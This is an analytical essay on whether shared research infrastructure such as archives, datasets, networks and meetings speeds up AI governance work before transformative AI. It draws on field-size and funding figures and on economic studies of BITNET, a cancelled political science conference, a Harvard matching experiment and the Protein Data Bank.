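# Does shared research infrastructure speed up AI governance work before transformative AI arrives?

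## What the question asks

AI governance is the study and practice of the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. It includes, for example, a law requiring AI companies to report accidents, and research on what that law should require. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) still called the field new and relatively neglected, and described its subject as how humanity can best manage the transition to a world with advanced AI.

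Much of the work is preparation for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could do most office work and most scientific research would count. Nobody knows when such AI will arrive, but some funders of this research think it may be only a few years away, as the head of AI grantmaking at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, wrote in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). If they are right, there is little time to work out good rules.

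Researchers and funders have responded in part by building things the whole field can use, such as archives, databases and networks. They hope that researchers who know each other and can see each other's work will produce useful policy work sooner. This is plausible, but these projects take money and attention, so anyone considering funding, building or joining one needs to know exactly what benefits it is supposed to bring.

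### Field-building, infrastructure and policy-relevant work

Field-building is work that strengthens a research field (its people, tools, funding and connections) without itself answering the field's questions. For example, BlueDot Impact trains newcomers to AI safety and gives some of them grants to change careers. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, also does field-building when it runs workshops and fellowships. CAIS's *Field Building Projects* gives the aims as supporting existing researchers and lowering the barriers for new ones.

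Shared infrastructure is the part of field-building that many researchers use, such as a database of AI incidents, unlike a fellowship, which helps the person who holds it. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, listed such databases as fundable, along with conferences and websites that track companies' safety commitments. The narrower term "shared platform" means an online place where researchers post, find and discuss each other's work.

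Policy-relevant work is research, drafting or advice that a decision-maker in government or a company could use in a particular decision. For example, researchers at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, developed frameworks for third-party compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether an AI company follows its own safety rules (GovAI, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). A company board deciding whether to hire a reviewer could use that work immediately. A history of how steam power changed wages might be better scholarship without being useful for any particular decision. Coefficient Giving suggested that its applicants ask whether any of the likelier results of their research would have concrete implications for strategy or policy.

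Much of the field's output would fail a strict version of that test. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts the field into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could act and by what means, and work that prescribes particular policies. When the review appeared, the literature on the problem was better organised than the literature on concrete proposals. Prescriptions depend on the earlier work, so infrastructure that helps people clarify the problem may eventually help policy, but only indirectly and with a delay, which matters if the work must be done before transformative AI arrives.

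### Four kinds of infrastructure

Projects that go by the name of infrastructure do at least four different jobs.

Some shared research infrastructure stores unpublished work. Governance researchers write many memos and drafts that only a few colleagues see. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of mostly public material, suggests that a significant part of the field's key work was unpublished, and estimates that the review captured at best about 70% of the research on many of its questions. An archive such as TAIGA, which serves AI governance researchers, addresses that gap.

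Others organise public documents, where the problem is that there are too many. AGORA is a dataset of AI laws and other governance documents associated with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how researchers classified more than 1,000 of these documents by characteristics including the risks and industries they cover and their legislative status. Someone looking for every document on one risk in one industry can then start from a filtered list.

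Other projects connect people. AI Safety Connect, for example, holds side events at the international AI summits, where researchers and policymakers meet. They often share knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which official is drafting what.

The remaining job is to synthesise evidence. The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brings together the findings of many studies. Users of an archive or a dataset have to work through the material themselves, but a synthesis makes the findings available to everyone, including officials who will never open the underlying papers.

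These jobs overlap, and one project can do several of them, but each removes a different delay. A better index of statutes, for example, does not help a researcher find a colleague's draft. Evidence that one kind of infrastructure works is therefore only weak evidence that the others do.

### How large the field is and who pays for it

The latest full count is McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on AI safety. Non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy, had 49 organisations and the equivalent of 500 full-time staff, up from about 100 staff in 2022. Technical safety research had about 600. A table at the end of the analysis still adds up to 45 non-technical organisations and 489 staff, and people often quote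 the 45.

These numbers are rough. McAleese counted 25 staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned transformative AI. Other readers named missing policy groups, and one expected the table to undercount overall, because many relevant people work at places that do not call themselves AI safety organisations. About 85 of the 489 staff in the table, or roughly one in six, work at the European AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These are government bodies, where people use research as well as produce it.

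MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, commissioned a newer headcount of the whole field in spring 2026 and planned to publish it later that year. The contractor who did much of the counting explains in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) that the count is difficult because some people hold posts at several organisations and are counted more than once, while contractors may be missed. In mid-2026 the head of the French think tank CeSIA was still using McAleese's figures in the essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, which compares them with the 3,907 non-governmental organisations that the UN climate convention had admitted as observers by late 2025. The comparison is a little unfair, since many of those observers do other things besides climate work, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

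Public bodies and AI companies pay their own governance staff, and philanthropists fund most of the other work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025, about 70% of all the giving listed for that year in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The next largest donors in 2025 were Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, at $35 million. Manifund expects much more giving in 2026, including about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview.

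These sums all cover AI safety as a whole, including technical research, and governance gets an unknown share. The closest thing to a governance figure comes from a Coefficient Giving job advertisement, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, which says that new AI policy grantmakers will allocate tens of millions of dollars a year.

Money is probably not the scarcest input for a new infrastructure project. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when the organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, the millions of dollars that person would have granted usually sit unspent for another year. A new platform competes more for grantmakers' time, and later researchers' time, than for money. Because so much of the field's funding depends on a single source, it may also be less secure than its growth suggests. Chen (2026), in *Open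 questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose fortune is behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both have much of their wealth tied up in AI, so a crash in AI companies would also affect the people who study how to govern them.

### Three meanings of "speeds up"

The claim that infrastructure speeds up governance work can mean that researchers finish the same work earlier, that they finish better work by the same date, or that a government or company makes a decision earlier or makes a better one. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and each needs its own evidence.

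Suppose a regulator is consulting on whether AI companies should submit to third-party compliance reviews, and the consultation closes on 1 June. A researcher writing a submission finds a colleague's unpublished memo on the same subject on a shared platform. The memo might save two weeks of work, so that the submission goes in on 15 May instead of 29 May. Or it might save no time but contain an objection the researcher had missed, making the 29 May submission stronger. In either case, the regulator may or may not write a different rule.

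Judging any of these effects requires comparing what happened after the researcher opened the platform with what would have happened without the infrastructure. The time saved depends on when the researcher would have finished anyway, and in a field of some 500 people, a colleague might well have emailed the memo. The effect on quality depends on how other reviewers would have left the draft, and on what the researcher would have done with the hours spent browsing the platform. The effect on the decision depends on what rule the regulator would have written based on everyone else's advice.

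A simple before-and-after comparison would not separate the effect of shared infrastructure from the field's overall growth. McAleese estimates that the non-technical field grew fivefold between 2022 and 2025, and Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. If an archive had opened in 2022, there would have been far more governance research three years later even if nobody had used it.

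The deadline is what separates the value of earlier work from the value of better work. Without one, the two are more or less interchangeable: a paper that is two weeks early brings two more weeks of use, and its author can always spend those weeks on improving it. Now suppose that a submission is worth *v* if it arrives by the closing date *D* and nothing afterwards. Write *T*₀ for the date on which the researcher would finish without the platform and *T*₁ for the date with it. The expected gain from finishing earlier is

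*v* × [P(*T*₁ ≤ *D*) − P(*T*₀ ≤ *D*)],

where P stands for probability. Time saved has value only so far as it carries work across the line. If the platform instead raises the worth of the submission from *v* to *v*′ and leaves its date alone, the expected gain is

(*v*′ − *v*) × P(*T*₀ ≤ *D*),

and this counts only for work that would have been on time anyway.

Some made-up numbers show how far apart these can be. Suppose 100 papers would be finished at an even rate over the 100 days around the deadline, so that 50 are in time. A platform that saves ten days on each brings the number to 60, a gain worth ten papers. A platform that makes each paper 10% more valuable and saves no time yields a gain worth five. But if all 100 papers would have been ready a month before the deadline, the ten days are worth nothing and the 10% improvement is worth ten papers. So the same ten days can be the best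 thing a platform offers or no use at all, depending on where the work stood to begin with. (Authors who finish early can of course put the spare days into revision, in which case the gain shows up as quality, and a count of finishing dates will miss it.)

Good research can be ready in time and still not change the decision. Dafoe gives the example of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, the most serious plan for international control of nuclear weapons. It drew on the technical expertise of people like Robert Oppenheimer and was available while governments were negotiating. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, nearly blocked the plan, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal, distorted it and argued for it badly, and faster research would not have prevented either problem.

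Dafoe also concludes from such cases that research supplies assets for later decisions. These include written answers, but also competent advisers, their credibility and their connections to people in power. In 2020 Dafoe guessed, without a calculation, that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies in assets other than the written product. If that is anywhere near right, a platform could bring every paper forward by a month and still affect only a small part of the field's value. A series of meetings that sped up no papers could still leave better advisers in place when a decision came up.

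## The argument for shared infrastructure, link by link

### Why build a field instead of buying answers

Dafoe's guess that about 80% of the value lies outside the written product comes from a two-stage model. Research produces assets, and later somebody, perhaps a head of state, a general, a chief executive or an AI researcher, uses them to make an important decision. The assets include written answers, well-connected advisers, a shared perception of the risks and a more cooperative outlook.

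People disagree about which of these are worth paying for. Under what Dafoe calls the product model, a funder pays for written answers to specific questions. Research on Covid-19 vaccines fits this model well, because everyone knew what the product would be and what it was for. Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from the research's effects on people. Specialists from other disciplines start to work on AI, researchers become more competent by doing research, thoughtful people gain authority, the network grows, and junior researchers get training and jobs.

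The argument for the second model depends on uncertainty about the future. Dafoe imagines a world in which military competition over AI has become dangerous and governments want to control it internationally. A workable agreement would depend on which governments are strong, what the risks are, who believes in them, and which parts of AI development anyone can control. A blueprint written many years ahead is almost certain to fail. But someone who has tried to write one has thought through the complications and can apply what they learned when the real situation arrives, including lessons that are hard to write down.

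The precedent is nuclear weapons, which H. G. Wells imagined in 1913. His idea helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control atomic bombs or face an arms race. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells could not have foreseen, such as espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the rules of the UN Security Council. Dafoe concludes that AI governance needs experts on a wide range of subjects who can adapt what they know and have trusted access to decision-makers.

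Muehlhauser (2021), who led AI governance grantmaking at what is now Coefficient Giving, gave similar advice in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. After hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field, Muehlhauser found very little consensus on which intermediate goals would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. One sensible response was to spend years building credibility to be useful in a later "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years when the most consequential decisions might be made.

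Dafoe still thinks that insisting on good research products may be the best way to build the field, much as governments award science grants on merit but justify the budget by the trained people and new businesses that result. Dafoe also allows in a footnote that the product model fits better as particular problems become clearer and more urgent. The extreme case is drafting a constitution for an important new institution. So as decisions get closer, a platform needs to do more to help people finish documents and can rely less on general preparation.

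Some events since 2020 fit the field-building model. Dafoe left GovAI for DeepMind, and explained in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that an adviser inside the company understands its decisions better and can reach more of the people who make them. Jade Leung, who had worked closely with Dafoe at GovAI, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI institute. Another GovAI researcher, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a vice-chair. GovAI found that about 60% of its alumni were in longer-term AI governance jobs a year after their fellowships.

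It is hard to know how much credit GovAI deserves for this. It received 18,000 fellowship applications in 2025 and took about 80 people, who would probably have found good jobs anyway. A fellowship is also a much bigger intervention than a platform, because three months of supervised research among colleagues is more likely to change someone's career than an account on a website.

A Cambridge researcher commenting on Dafoe's essay expected colleagues at the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence to agree with a lot of it. The commenter described the Cambridge researchers' own strategy in similar terms, dividing it into four parts: understand the risks, develop solutions together with policymakers and technologists, put those solutions into practice through extensive engagement, and foster a global community of people working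 on the problem. Including engagement explicitly is a useful correction, because a plan for a research platform can easily leave it out.

### How a platform is supposed to help

TAIGA, the AI Governance Archive, is a good case because its aims are on record. Corfield's appeal for money to keep the platform online, *Site maintenance, grant writing, and leadership handover*, lists six: spreading useful findings, helping researchers find collaborators, avoiding duplicated effort, bringing newcomers up to speed, giving leaders data for allocating resources, and supporting events such as workshops.

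Once a researcher has spent a month writing a memo, letting ten colleagues read it takes almost no extra work. But they can read it only if they know it exists and the researcher is willing to share it. TAIGA admitted only qualified researchers because, as Corfield explained, sharing unpublished material takes more context and trust than sharing a published paper.

Spreading findings should raise the quality of research, because the next author can start from the previous author's conclusions and the objections to them. It can also stop two people from doing the same project, but plans and early drafts matter more for this than finished papers, which appear after the second researcher has already done much of the work. Newcomers gain because they can read what established researchers have been passing around privately. *Advanced AI Governance* makes a similar case for literature reviews,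 which are intended to reduce the field's "research debt", roughly the extra effort newcomers need to understand a literature that nobody has organised.

Finding collaborators and organising events require a reliable record of who is working on what. With such a record, a researcher who needs a co-author with a background in export controls can search for one instead of asking around, and a workshop organiser knows whom to invite. This mostly benefits people with few contacts, since someone who has worked in the field for ten years already knows who is working on what.

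Informing leaders is probably the weakest of the six. If an archive holds forty memos on one subject and two on another, a research director might move someone to the second subject. But the archive alone can't show whether that subject is neglected, whether the people working on it don't upload their drafts, or whether it isn't worth much work.

Even so, the six aims and Dafoe's argument together make a fairly strong case for shared infrastructure. Nobody knows which decisions will matter most, so the field needs many people who can respond to whichever ones come up. A good platform can help everyone in the field prepare a little better for whatever they end up working on, so its funder doesn't have to guess the question in advance, as someone commissioning a single paper does.

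### From a platform to a lasting decision

The case still lacks an account of how a better-prepared researcher leads to a better policy. Mayne (2017), in *Théories du changement*, a guide for evaluators of public programmes, distinguishes a chain of expected results from a theory of change. The chain lists the steps from an activity to its final effect. It becomes a theory of change only when the planner also states what has to be true for each step to lead to the next. The project can fail if any of these assumptions is false.

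For a shared platform the chain has seven links.

| Link | Assumption | What would show it false | Does the builder control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Researchers use the platform | It offers something they cannot get more easily by emailing a colleague | Members join and stop visiting, or read and never post | Largely |
| 2. It saves them time or improves their work | The material is relevant and they would not have found it anyway | Regular users cannot name any work that would have gone differently without it | Largely |
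| 3. They finish the work sooner or better | They put the saved time into the same work, and nothing else delays it | Users finish no earlier than similar non-users, and reviewers rate their work no higher | No, but it can help |
| 4. The work reaches a decision-maker | Somebody turns it into a usable proposal and has access to the right person | The officials or company staff handling the decision never meet the work, even second-hand | No, but it can help |
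| 5. It changes the decision | The decision is still open, and advice can affect it | The decision-maker would have chosen the same option on other people's advice | No |
| 6. The change lasts | Later governments, courts or managers keep it, and somebody enforces it | Repeal, a loophole or non-enforcement | No |
| 7. All this happens before transformative AI | The delays at all the earlier links add up to less than the time left | Transformative AI arrives while the work is in draft or the rule is not yet in force | No |

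The platform's users have to post on it as well as read it. Posting takes time and mostly benefits other people, and a candid memo can embarrass its author if it leaks. If everyone waits for others to post first, there will be nothing to read.

Finding something useful doesn't guarantee better research. A former user, commenting on Corfield's appeal, recalled that TAIGA had helped them find new and speculative ideas. This is some evidence that the platform improved somebody's work, but it doesn't show whether the person would have found the ideas anyway or whether any of them led to a better paper.

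Researchers can also save time on a project without finishing it sooner. Mayne's example is a programme that teaches mothers about children's nutrition. If the children eat more vegetables but less of some other nourishing food, they may be no better off, even though the teaching worked. A researcher who saves two weeks may likewise spend them on a different paper, or finish the draft early and then wait two weeks for a co-author.

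There are several more jobs between a finished paper and a decision. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke 2022) describes a sequence that starts with strategy research to identify good high-level goals and tactics research to find plans for reaching them. Policy development then turns a plan into a precise request worded for its recipient. Next, advocates work out who should make the request, to whom and when, and civil servants or company staff put the policy into practice. A research platform mostly serves the people at the beginning of this sequence. Mayne's nutrition programme has a similar weakness if it trains mothers but someone else in the household decides what the children eat.

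Clarke points out that advocacy also informs research, because people who advocate a policy learn things that should change the proposal. A platform open only to researchers could miss much of what they learn. Its users might keep improving an idea that every advocate already knows is politically impossible.

Even if the proposal reaches the right official, its effect on policy is hard to establish. *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy* (Tsui, Hearn and Young, 2014), a review for the development think tank ODI, found that policy work usually has several objectives, which can change at short notice, and that the links between cause and effect are unpredictable. It therefore discusses whether an organisation should claim only to have contributed to a policy change, instead of attributing the change to its own work. Outside events make attribution harder still. In the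 nutrition example, a fall in vegetable prices could improve children's diets without any help from the programme. Similarly, a widely reported AI accident could lead to a law that a platform's users had been recommending, even if their recommendations had no effect.

Changing a decision is useful only if the change is good. Muehlhauser found little agreement about which goals were worth pursuing, so a platform could help its users produce an excellent proposal for the wrong policy. A wrong policy does more damage if it lasts. Clarke warns against policies that could turn out to be harmful, for example by limiting what later policymakers can do, and notes that a subtle loophole can make a regulation useless. So "the change lasts" supports the argument only if we assume the field has chosen well.

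The deadline applies to the whole sequence, which is why Mayne recommends putting even rough dates on a chain of results. A month saved on a draft is a small part of the total if advocates then need a year to find a sponsor and a legislature needs two more years to pass the proposal. Many people want to speed up governance research because they expect transformative AI soon, but Clarke observes that slowly growing a large field of experts looks less promising in that case. This objection applies less to a platform that helps existing experts than to one whose main benefit is training new ones.

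The chain is shorter when the platform improves advice instead of papers, since advice also counts as policy-relevant work. Someone who already advises a minister can read a good memo on Monday and use it in a meeting on Tuesday, without anyone having to publish anything or find an advocate. This version of the argument is the closest to Dafoe's and the strongest, because the adviser already has access and the platform has to supply only knowledge. But it works only if such advisers use the platform. A platform that admits researchers but excludes officials gets this benefit only from the few researchers who also advise someone in power.

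### How far the builder's control extends

*Outcome Mapping*, BetterEvaluation's guide to a planning method for projects that depend on other people's behaviour, separates what a project controls (its own resources and activities) from what it can only influence. On a strict reading, a platform's builder controls none of the seven links, because it can't force researchers to log in.

The builder has a good deal of control over the first two, since it decides whom to admit, what to put in the archive before it opens, how well the search works and how long an upload takes. If researchers stay away or find nothing relevant, the builder can see this within months, ask them why and change the platform.

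The builder has less control once a user stops using the infrastructure. The user's employer sets the deadlines, and co-authors cause their own delays. The builder can make a paper slightly less likely to be late or ignored, for instance by sending members a list of open government consultations with their closing dates, but cannot finish the paper or arrange for an official to read it. Governments, courts and AI companies determine whether the paper's advice changes a decision, whether that change lasts and when transformative AI arrives.

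Some organisations do more than run a platform. GovAI answers requests for expert input from governments and AI companies, and has seconded staff to a British government department and to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. This gives it some control over whether research reaches a decision-maker. A project that only runs an archive or a database has to rely on somebody else to get research to decision-makers, and its funder should know who that is before funding it.

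The difference matters when builders describe their own success. In *Expanded collaboration to boost critical AI governance data and tracking tool*, CSET, the Georgetown centre behind AGORA, announced that it would work with Purdue, MIT and Carnegie Mellon to expand the dataset, which it called foundational to AI governance research and decision-making. CSET can check the claim about research by counting users and asking what they did with the data. To check the claim about decision-making, it would need to know what officials would have decided without AGORA, which it can't learn from its usage figures.

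## Whether shared infrastructure has sped up research in other fields

CSET cannot observe how research would have gone without AGORA, but economists who study science have found cases in which some researchers had shared infrastructure and similar researchers did not. American universities joined an early computer network in different years during the 1980s, a hurricane kept several thousand political scientists from meeting in 2012, and Harvard Medical School let a research team assign its scientists to rooms at random. Comparing the two groups in each case tests the middle steps of the chain, namely whether infrastructure saves researchers time or improves their work, and whether they then finish sooner or produce better results.

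Most of these studies count collaborations, which are easy to count because joint papers list their co-authors. These counts don't show whether working together produced results faster. Two researchers who meet through a platform may finish in three months what would have taken either of them six, or they may spend those three months agreeing on an outline and publish later than one of them would have alone.

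### Finding people

Boudreau, Brady and colleagues ran the one randomised experiment, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (2017). They worked with Harvard Medical School on a grant competition for new uses of medical imaging, with up to $800,000 to award. Applicants had to attend one of three evening events, and 402 researchers did. The organisers randomly split each evening's participants among four rooms, where they spent 90 minutes viewing and discussing posters of each other's ideas.

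Two people who shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together than two people who came on the same night but sat in different rooms. The chance for any given pair was still small, rising from 0.16% to 0.28%. Nineteen pairs from shared rooms applied together, and about 11 would have done so at the rate for separate rooms, so the result depends on about eight extra pairs. In the simplest comparison, chance alone would produce a gap that large between 5% and 10% of the time. Participants spent about 600 hours in those rooms altogether, or roughly 75 hours for each extra pair. Each extra pair produced a grant application, which is several steps short of a research finding.

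The experiment also suggests that an online directory wouldn't make such conversations redundant. Every participant received a booklet with the names, contact details and posters of everyone who had attended on any of the three nights, and Harvard already had a searchable website of its researchers. The conversations still made a difference, most of all to pairs in the same clinical area, who might have seemed the most likely to find each other without help. Because everyone had the booklet and the website, the experiment can't show how much those helped.

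Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, studied a much bigger meeting. In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual conference less than 48 hours before the start because Hurricane Isaac was approaching New Orleans. The programme was already public, so the economists knew who would have been there. They measured how often participants later wrote papers together, and compared the change in 2012 with the change at the Midwest Political Science Association's similar conference, which had met as usual that April. If political scientists had collaborated less in general that year, the Midwest figures would have fallen too.

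The study covers 17,467 academics at eight conferences between 2009 and 2012. The cancellation cut a participant's chance of later co-authoring a paper with another participant by 16%. The lost collaborations were between people at different institutions, since colleagues in the same building could meet without the conference.

According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, which reported on an earlier draft, the people due to attend should have produced 624 joint papers but published only 548. The cancelled programme named about 4,200 people, so the loss was just under two papers per hundred people. If a conference for all 500 people in non-technical AI safety work led to joint papers at the same rate, it would produce about nine. The true number could be lower, because people in such a small field are more likely to know each other already.

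The hurricane also stopped the job interviews that take place at the conference. Some of the missing papers may be ones people would have written with colleagues at a new job, and a research platform wouldn't produce those. In the other direction, the programme lists co-authors who never planned to travel, which makes the conference look less useful than it was. Neither problem seems big enough to remove the effect. But a political scientist who didn't meet a co-author in New Orleans may have written the paper alone or with somebody else, so 76 missing joint papers could mean far fewer than 76 missing papers overall.

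A shared platform has more in common with BITNET, an early version of the internet that gave academics email, mailing lists and access to remote files. Three institutions had connected by the end of 1981, and 225 had by 1990. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) tracked what 270 American universities published in seven electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991. Once both universities in a pair had joined BITNET, their rate of collaboration rose by about 40%. This estimate adjusts for changes in their engineering departments, such as research spending and the number of doctorates.

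The gains were uneven. Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the universities into thirds by their earlier research funding. Collaboration between universities in the top and middle thirds rose by 133%. There was no clear increase between two universities in the top third, or in any pair that included one from the bottom third. This partly supports the hope that a platform helps people with few contacts. The network mainly helped researchers who had something to offer but lacked connections, and it did much less for universities with little research of their own.

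Universities chose whether to join BITNET, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the hurricane. A university might have joined because its engineers already planned to work with people elsewhere. Agrawal and Goldfarb found no significant rise in collaboration between pairs of universities in the years before both joined, and no effect when only one had joined, so the network probably did help. But they could not isolate universities that joined for reasons unrelated to collaboration, and they describe the network as having facilitated the increase rather than caused it.

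Among pairs of a top and a middle university, the increase was several times greater for those close together, such as MIT and Northeastern in the Boston area, even though email saves the most travel for people who live far apart. Perhaps email is most useful to people who can also meet. This and the Harvard result are reasons to fund a platform along with a regular meeting, and to expect less from a platform alone.

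### More papers and better papers

Agrawal and Goldfarb could not tell whether BITNET made researchers more productive overall. They had no data on how much time or money went into the papers, and the seven journals published a fairly constant number of articles, so more joint papers meant fewer from single universities. Total publications did rise at the middle-ranked universities that joined, but they were especially cautious about this result, since a university that was improving for other reasons might also have joined the network.

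Patent counts aren't limited by a fixed number of journal pages. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, compared inventors before and after universities adopted BITNET, and found that those with university connections increased their patenting substantially, mainly through new teams. This is better evidence that a network can increase total output as well as redistribute it. Patents are very different from policy memos, though, and the increase could have come from more hours of work as well as from better use of the same hours.

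Evidence on quality is weaker because most studies have to infer quality from where a paper was published or how often it was cited. Campos and colleagues found that joint papers by people due to attend the cancelled conference appeared in journals ranked five places lower, on average, than joint papers by people whose conference took place. They think the conferences helped people find better-suited co-authors. They also mention earlier work that found papers on the cancelled conference's programme became less likely to be cited. That result may reflect publicity more than quality, because nobody heard the talks.

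*Communication costs in science* (2024) studies NSFNET, the national research network that the US National Science Foundation funded. It reports that citations per paper rose by more than 10% after an institution connected, mostly at middle- and top-ranked institutions. But citations between disciplines fell, while citations within a field rose. A similar shift would hurt AI governance, where a proposal for third-party audits may need a lawyer, an accountant and a computer scientist. A platform that makes it easier to find similar people could lead its users to read more but learn less from other fields.

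### Building on stored work

With an archive, unlike a meeting, the person who made the material and the person who uses it may never speak. Biological resource centres are a well-studied example. They store living materials such as cell cultures, check that they are labelled correctly, and send them to other laboratories. Without these centres, a biologist who wants to repeat or extend an experiment has to ask the original laboratory for the cells, which it may have lost or contaminated.

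Scientists tend to deposit their most important materials, so simply comparing deposited materials with others would overstate the centres' effect on research. Furman and Stern (2006), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, avoided this bias by studying materials that moved into a centre for reasons unrelated to their scientific value. They linked each deposit to the journal article that described the material, then compared the change in how heavily later research drew on that article after the move with the change for other articles. They found that the centres did receive better discoveries, and also made later researchers more likely to build on them.

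Stern told MIT News that access to stored materials makes the next round of research cheaper and more precise. TAIGA's founders were counting on the same mechanism. However, Furman and Stern measured it through citations, which show that a later team used the earlier work but not how much time it saved. The effect also grew over the years after a deposit, which makes it less useful to a field with a deadline.

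A more recent study, *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies* (Dorantes-Gilardi et al., 2025), examined biobanks, which hold human biological samples and data about their donors. Biobanks that were more open to outside researchers had more impact, as did those with good data, especially linked medical records. The quantity of data mattered less. These are correlations, and a well-run biobank may be both more open and better in other ways. Still, they suggest that the builder of a governance dataset should link each law to its amendments and enforcement record before adding more laws.

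Dorantes-Gilardi and colleagues also found that, on average, 41.1% of the articles that used a biobank cited none of its reference papers, and 59.6% had a member of the biobank as a co-author. An archive that measures its use by counting citations may therefore miss much of it. And if outsiders mostly use an archive by working with its staff, the staff may be as important as the collection.

### Calendar time

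Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how long the research itself took. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when a team collected its experimental data and when it deposited the finished structure, so the time between the two dates shows how long most of the work after data collection took. The archive also holds standard measures of how well each structure fits the data, so biologists can compare the quality of two structures without relying on anyone's opinion.

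Hill and Stein studied how rivalry affects this work. They took 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive, and used what biologists already knew about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Teams working on proteins with higher predicted citations were more likely to have a rival. They also finished sooner and did worse work, but that might only mean that these proteins are harder to solve well.

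To separate the effect of competition from that of difficulty, Hill and Stein compared other laboratories with structural genomics consortia, which governments and other funders had set up to fill gaps in the archive. The consortia cared less about publishing first. If difficulty alone explained the lower quality of work on promising proteins, the consortia's work on them should have suffered just as much, but it suffered less. By this comparison, competition made laboratories finish highly promising proteins over four months (about 20%) sooner than unpromising ones and lowered the quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

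About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fell short of the sharpness that drug designers need. Later teams improved many of the poor structures, usually by running a new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that this cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion over the archive's history. Working more slowly the first time would have cost less. So finishing earlier is weak evidence of progress unless somebody also checks the work.

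The consortia are a more encouraging example. On average, they deposited their structures over a year sooner than ordinary laboratories, and the quality of the structures was about the same for unpromising proteins and better for promising ones. The consortia were probably faster in large part because they rarely wrote papers, whereas an ordinary laboratory usually keeps a structure to itself until it has a manuscript ready for a journal. Only 19% of the consortia's structures have an associated publication, compared with 83% for everyone else.

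This is the largest time saving in any of these studies, and it came from releasing results as soon as others could use them. The consortia did work on smaller and simpler proteins, but adjusting for size barely changes the gap. Their structures typically had seven authors instead of four, and larger teams and a more routine way of working probably account for some of the year saved. The dates also leave out everything before data collection, including growing the crystals, which can be the hardest part.

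Infrastructure that works by introducing people takes much longer to produce results. Joint papers between two universities began to increase in the year after both had joined BITNET, but rose substantially only in the second and third years. Campos and colleagues counted only papers published more than two years after the conference, because they judged that earlier papers were mostly finished before their authors could have met there. New introductions are therefore unlikely to produce many finished papers in time for a funder who expects the important decisions within three years. Conversations can affect advice sooner, but none of these economists measured advice.

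### What should carry over to AI governance

Meetings probably help AI governance researchers find collaborators, as they do in medicine and political science. Political science is a close comparison because its researchers use similar methods and also share few machines. The case is stronger because AI governance has grown fivefold in three years, so most of its researchers are newcomers who haven't had time to meet everyone.

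The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. BITNET replaced telephone calls and letters, whereas governance researchers already have email, video calls and group chats. A new platform has to improve on those, so 40% is much too optimistic a forecast. The Harvard experiment is a better guide because its participants already had modern ways of finding each other, but it tested a compulsory event with money at stake. Few people will spend 90 minutes reading strangers' posters on a website without a similar incentive.

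Stored work in AI governance is only partly comparable to biologists' archives. A cell culture from a resource centre is useful because the centre has checked it and other laboratories can grow the same cells. A memo on how to license AI developers has no such guarantee. Its argument may depend on a law that has since changed or on what models could do when it was written, and careful readers may disagree about whether it was ever right. Collections of laws are closer to the biologists' archives, because the text of a statute is the same for everyone and a researcher can check whether AGORA records its legislative status correctly. Deciding whether the statute covers a particular risk takes more judgement.

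The consortia's practice of releasing results without a paper is also harder to copy than it looks. It worked partly because other scientists could use the Protein Data Bank to judge a structure that no journal had reviewed. Policy memos have no equivalent measure. Readers have to trust the author or check the reasoning themselves, and if forty people each spend two hours checking a memo, they may use up the time its author saved. A short review by two people who know the subject could give readers much of the same assurance within a week. Even then, most of the benefit would go to readers willing to act on unfinished work, such as an adviser with a meeting the next day.

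The lack of agreed measures also makes the platform harder to judge. Hill and Stein could tell that racing teams did worse work because they had a score for each structure. If a governance platform helped its users finish a month earlier but their arguments got slightly worse, its builder might notice only the time saved.

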